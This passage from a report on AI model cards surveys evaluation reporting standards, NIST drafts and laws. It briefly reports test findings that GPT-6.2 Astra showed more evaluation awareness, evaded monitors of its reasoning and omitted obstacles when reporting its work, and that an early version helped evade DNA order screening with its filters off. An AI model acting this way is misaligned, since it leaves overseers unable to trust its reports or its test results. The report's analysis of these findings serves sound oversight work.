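But OpenAI still has no threshold for some tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's description of a simulated laboratory project by Sequitur Research, in which the model has to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design experiments to check the results. OpenAI says it does not yet know what result would be concerning. The gap that Reed and colleagues found in 2025 therefore remains for at least one of the most realistic tests.

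In its September model card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low". It raised the rating because of recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity tests, not because of a benchmark score. Readers can follow the reasoning, but they could not have known beforehand which evidence would change the rating.

Companies have also become more willing to publish bad news. One of the main findings in OpenAI's model card for GPT-6.2 Astra is that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz doubts that the similar scores on most other alignment tests are reassuring. If models recognise tests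 more often, a constant score could hide a decline in alignment.

Outside testing has had the clearest practical benefit. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the same model under several safeguard configurations. When SecureBio switched off the separate filters that screen for biological content, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under similar conditions. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

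OpenAI would have missed the weakness if it had tested only the complete product, so model cards should report the exact configuration with every refusal rate. The schedule was tight, with SecureBio receiving access on 26 October and delivering its first findings four days later. It received the updated versions on 6 November and finished its report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, but the public summary did not appear until 2 December, so early customers had to decide whether to use the model before they could read it.

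Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also has a section on an outside assessment by METR of the model's capabilities, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Has length brought clarity?

Model cards are quickly getting longer. OpenAI's own tests of the reasoning trace take up about seven pages of its GPT-5.6 card, published in July 2026. The chapter on monitorability in its GPT-6 Astra card, published eight weeks later, runs to about 28 pages. Google is the only large developer that has kept its cards short.

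The extra pages contain information that did not exist in 2025, especially about reasoning traces and agents, but they are hard to use. Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards regularly, skips the parts that look as expected, and Turner needed a weekend to work through the GPT-6.2 card while concentrating on 16 pages about biology. A procurement officer or journalist is unlikely to spend that much time on a card.

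OpenAI's summaries help readers find a card's main conclusions. The GPT-5.6 card opens with the six things the company considers most important, and the GPT-6.2 card has a safety overview. But a reader who wants to check one score still has to search for the conditions under which it was measured. The number of prompts behind the gore scores is missing from the results table, and shortening the card would not fix that.

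### Developers' reasons for leaving things out

Safety is the most persuasive reason for withholding findings from a model card. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get new ideas for biological threats from a version without safeguards. It withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to dangerous ideas. It instead published the experts' overall verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats (quoted in Turner). This is a sensible compromise, although OpenAI could safely add how long the experts worked and how many attempts they made.

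Keeping test data private is another good reason. For a test called Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis. The model is unlikely to have seen the results in training, and publishing them would remove that advantage. With only 21 items, however, each item is worth almost 5 percentage points if predictions are scored as right or wrong, so the test can detect only large differences between models.

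Concern about contamination can also lead a developer to publish more results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the benchmark's old software vulnerabilities, so it built a new set from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't measure contamination directly. Still, the 100% score alone would give readers a very different idea of Astra's ability.

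Changes in method are a weaker excuse. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns against comparing its safety scores with those in older cards, because its policies, graders and data have changed. It also reruns the latest versions of earlier models, so their scores can differ from those published at launch. Both practices are reasonable. But OpenAI did not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened after release, because it had changed its simulation too much for a fair comparison. A forecast that nobody can check afterwards is of little use to outsiders. OpenAI promises to make such checks a priority in future cards.

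Developers may omit elicitation details because they could help attackers or are commercially valuable, though Reed and colleagues can only suggest these motives. In either case, Reed and colleagues recommend that the developer show the full procedure to an independent expert, who can then publicly confirm that the testing was sound. None of these reasons, stated or suspected, explains why a developer would leave out the number of prompts in a test or the number of runs.

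## What do reporting standards and laws ask for?

The laws now in force require developers to document or summarise certain safety tests, but let them decide most of the details. These laws would not have required OpenAI to publish the number of prompts behind its gore scores. Voluntary standards set much more detailed requirements. The most detailed of them, STREAM, makes reporting the number of test items a basic requirement, but so far only for chemical and biological tests.

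### STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues released the *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard in August 2025, after revising it with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It lists 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the results that would confirm it or rule it out, and a sample item |
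| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and type of items, scoring method, quality control, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Exact model version, active safeguards and elicitation methods |
| Model performance | 3 | Representative scores, uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores and how the testers recruited the people, or the reason for having none and another comparison |
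| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would disprove it, forecasts, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and notable disagreements |

Few tests have to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones. The baseline criteria also depend on whether a test has human scores. A test with an automated grader and a human baseline has to meet 23.

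Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a full-credit level, worth one point. These are the levels for four of them:

| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The capability tested, the type of attacker, the route of misuse and the AI abilities of concern | Why the test is a suitable measure, and its main limitations |
| Meaning of the score | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability | The score ranges that would count, the reasons for them, and whether the developer set them before the test |
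| Sample item | One item with an answer, redacted where necessary | Whether the item is typical of the test |
| Number of items | The number of different items the model attempted | For part of a longer test, the full length and how the developer chose the part |

In one of the standard's example passages, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. Science undergraduates score 60% on the test, which is probably much easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the skills, and would lead to further tests.

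All the information has to be in one document. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline if its report leaves out the human scores, even if the benchmark's creators published them. A link to a separate methodology page, as in Google's cards, would not count either.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer can get full marks for a badly designed test if readers can see the flaws from the description, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.

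A developer does not lose marks for leaving out a detail that is too dangerous to publish, provided it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement about it in the report. The statement is worth much more if the body assesses the method than if it only confirms receiving the information.

McCaslin and colleagues expect that others could extend STREAM to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement fairly easily. Most of the criteria on construction, elicitation, performance and baselines would also suit an ordinary performance test such as AIME, which has items, graders, runs and human scores too. The developer would only need to replace the threat with the intended use. But none of the 28 criteria is specifically about contamination, the reasoning trace or evaluation awareness, which a reasoning model's card also needs to cover.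 McCaslin and colleagues describe STREAM as version 1 and plan to update it.

They also say that STREAM is not enough for uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task. NIST, the US standards institute, has since started work on such studies. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February.

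### NIST's two drafts on benchmarks and documentation

NIST AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks for any subject, mainly for technical staff. NIST released it as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The international network of AI institutes was still citing the draft in July.

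The first two parts cover choosing benchmarks and running them. The third, on analysis and reporting, has three practices:

- **Analysis (3.1):** Evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors that reflect both the choice of items and the variation in the model's answers. The draft acknowledges that these may miss other sources of variation, such as the prompt format.
- **Sharing (3.2):** They should consider publishing the result for each item as well as the total. The draft lists the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.
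- **Qualified claims (3.3):** They should not generalise beyond what the benchmark covers, as Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, summarises the advice.

Under the third practice, a developer whose model solves 80% of SWE-bench Verified could claim that the model fixes most short, well-specified bugs in a set of popular Python projects, but not that it does 80% of a programmer's work.

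The researchers at Princeton University who asked NIST to cover reliability also wanted a firmer position on transcripts, which they consider a prerequisite for judging whether an agent is safe. When they checked transcripts from τ-bench, the customer-service test, the most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund. Final accuracy scores would not have revealed this.

A second criticism is that the NIST draft gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations raise this in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). They want results broken down by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics for systems used in areas such as housing and lending, much as the original model card proposal recommended. When NFHA tested how language models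 recommend homes, it found invented information and faulty prompts in the raw data that automated scoring had missed. The proposal would be hard to carry out soon because, by NFHA's own account, existing benchmarks were not designed to detect such discrimination.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that insurers and other non-technical readers increasingly rely on test results. A table of item-level results would be of little use to them without a plain statement of what the test covers.

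NIST's other draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), proposes templates for documenting datasets and models. NIST plans to submit these templates as the basis for an international standard. The draft recommends publishing documentation in forms that both people and machines can read, and including the date of the last update if the documentation contains information from after release. The requirements apply only to organisations that choose to claim conformity.

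This draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters, so it excludes filters and other safeguards. By that definition, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, although they can respond differently to the same harmful request. The definition is adequate for describing training but not for reporting refusal rates. Amironesei and Dunietz say they know of no principled way to include some safeguards without covering entire systems, and they ask reviewers for suggestions.

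### Guidance from the international network and Canada

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first document of this kind. Much of it concerns the records an evaluator should keep:

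- logs of the model's answers and of the automated grader's judgements
- the model version, the company that served it and the exact version of the test code
- the settings tried, the settings rejected and the reasons for the final choice
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them

Evaluators should also check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. If a model's output expresses suspicion that it is being tested, evaluators should report this with the results and discuss how it could affect them.

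The guidance does not cover adversarial testing, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results, and it only partly applies to agents. It also offers little help to evaluators who lack the resources to do everything, because the network regards the order of priorities as an open question.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's innovation department (ISED), is part of a series by members of the network and is more directly about publication. It proposes that every evaluator publish at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflict of interest. Disclosing conflicts of interest matters for model cards because the developer is usually testing its own product.

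ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive more sensitive material, and the developer may need full details of a weakness to fix it. For example, an evaluator who finds a new jailbreak could publish its success rate and send the prompts only to the developer and a government institute.

The paper also proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It compares two models by checking whether their intervals overlap, but a paired comparison is better when both models answered the same questions.

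### Three formats for recording results

Researchers have also designed forms that a developer or evaluator could fill in. The forms describe different things, so they work better together than as alternatives.

| Format | What one record describes | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| EvalCards | A model | Input and output types, languages tested, benchmark scores with metric and prompting method, safety results, outside risk assessments |
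| Eval Factsheets | A benchmark or other test | Who made it and why, what it measures, its data, its grading method, and its validity and reliability |
| Every Eval Ever | One test run | Who ran it, the model and how they accessed it, settings, scores and, optionally, every answer |

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) bases its reporting format on a review of 68 papers about evaluation reporting. It is separate from the similarly named *Evaluation Cards*. Its example cards use published information. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, has no metric for six of its 11 capability benchmarks, and no safety results or outside assessments. The format's main strength is that readers can see these gaps at a glance.

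The specimen is too brief for a reasoning model because it has no columns for the number of items, the uncertainty, the reasoning effort or the tools, although a developer could add these in footnotes. Unlike most standards, Dhar and colleagues' proposal asks developers to give outsiders a way to challenge a result and to publish a timetable for responding.

In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) propose 27 questions for a benchmark's makers to answer, some mandatory and some recommended. The makers' answers include the benchmark's purpose, its risk of contamination and any threats to its validity. Purpose matters because a quick test for guiding training may be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model. The makers answer the questions only once, and every model card that uses the benchmark can link to the answers. Each card still has to report the settings of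 its own run, because the factsheet cannot include them.

The settings belong in a common file format like the one introduced in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). The project provides software that converts results from three popular harnesses into this format, and by May 2026 it had collected more than 200,000 results. One field records whether a lower score is better, which a program that compares results cannot determine from the score alone.

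Batzner and colleagues keep conflicting scores for the same model and list the harness with each. For example, LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, has scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU because the testers used different harnesses. Batzner and colleagues also accept incomplete records, and mark a missing setting as missing instead of filling in a default value. This lets them include older results, but a file in the correct format can still lack the temperature or the token limit.

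### What the law requires

Article 53(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's training and testing, including evaluation results, and to give this file to the European Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter file. Annex XII lists its contents, which include the type and origin of any testing data but not the test results. Article 53 requires providers to publish only a summary of the training content.

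Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and to document adversarial tests. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duties in both articles began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026.

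Developers can use the EU's code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, to show that they comply. Appendix 3 of its safety chapter requires evaluations to have three properties, as the network also notes:

- **Internal validity:** The result is sound within the test. A model that found the answer file would undermine it.
- **External validity:** The result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would undermine it.
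- **Reproducibility:** Someone else could get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

A company that signs the safety chapter sends the AI Office a model report. The report describes how the company ran and scored each evaluation, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where applicable, how people performed. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This is a stronger requirement than STREAM's single example, because random selection prevents the developer from picking flattering samples. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

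California puts more emphasis on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report before or at release, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The law explicitly allows developers to put all this in a model card.

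SB 53 does not specify which benchmarks to run or how much detail a summary needs. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and explain any redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The prohibition gives published safety claims legal weight, but it might also encourage cautious lawyers to keep them vague.

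New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them. The amended law instead closely follows California's approach.

| Rule | Public | Only for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Testing process and evaluation results, on request |
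| EU code of practice | Summary of the model report, where necessary | Full model report, with sample inputs and outputs |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, and a transparency report with summaries of risk assessments | Regular summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models; reports of serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework and transparency report | Reports of serious incidents, within 72 hours |

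None of the four rules sets publication requirements for ordinary performance claims, so a developer can comply with all of them and still advertise a mathematics score without stating the test conditions.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, relies on auditors instead. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the standards require. It is unclear from the reported deadlines whether the auditors will look for unreported test results or publish their findings.

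### Objections to disclosure

The case for secrecy is strongest for test items. ISED concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce the risk of contamination substantially. A developer can still publish a few typical items and let an independent evaluator look for faults in the rest.

Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that evaluation results that help a customer choose a model can also help an attacker. This is a reason to withhold a pathogen's name or a working jailbreak, but not to withhold the grader's error rate.

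Developers may also object to the extra work, since they often write model cards under great time pressure. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own examples, they found that many criteria took only a few sentences. That is plausible for facts the developer already has, such as the model version, but a human baseline requires recruiting virologists, which is slow and expensive. STREAM therefore lets a developer explain why it has no baseline and offer another comparison.

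Box-ticking is harder to prevent. McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, with specific ones, such as whether it describes the question writers' experience. They also had five people use a late draft to grade two model reports, then clarified the wording. ISED warns that rigid templates can nevertheless encourage gaming. Even a perfectly completed form covers only the tests that the developer chose to report, so readers also need outside testing or an audit.

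### Which documents ask for which fields

| Field | Main documents that ask for it |
|---|---|
| What the test is meant to measure | STREAM, NIST AI 800-2, network guidance, Canada's paper, Eval Factsheets |
| Exact model version | STREAM, network guidance, Canada's paper |
| Number of items | STREAM |
| Results for each item | NIST AI 800-2 and Every Eval Ever (both optional) |
| Sample items | STREAM (one), EU code (five random samples, for the regulator) |
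| Temperature and similar settings | Network guidance, Canada's paper, Every Eval Ever |
| Reasoning effort | Network guidance |
| Active safeguards | STREAM, network guidance |
| Elicitation methods | STREAM, network guidance, EU code |
| Grader, and how well it agrees with people | STREAM, network guidance, Canada's paper |
| Uncertainty | STREAM, NIST AI 800-2, network guidance, Canada's paper, Every Eval Ever (where available) |
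| Human baseline | STREAM (or a reason for having none), EU code (where applicable) |
| Risk of contamination | Eval Factsheets |
| Signs of evaluation awareness | Network guidance |
| Languages tested | EvalCards |
| Who ran the test, or the part outsiders played | Canada's paper, EvalCards, Every Eval Ever, SB 53 |
| Results that would change the conclusion | STREAM |
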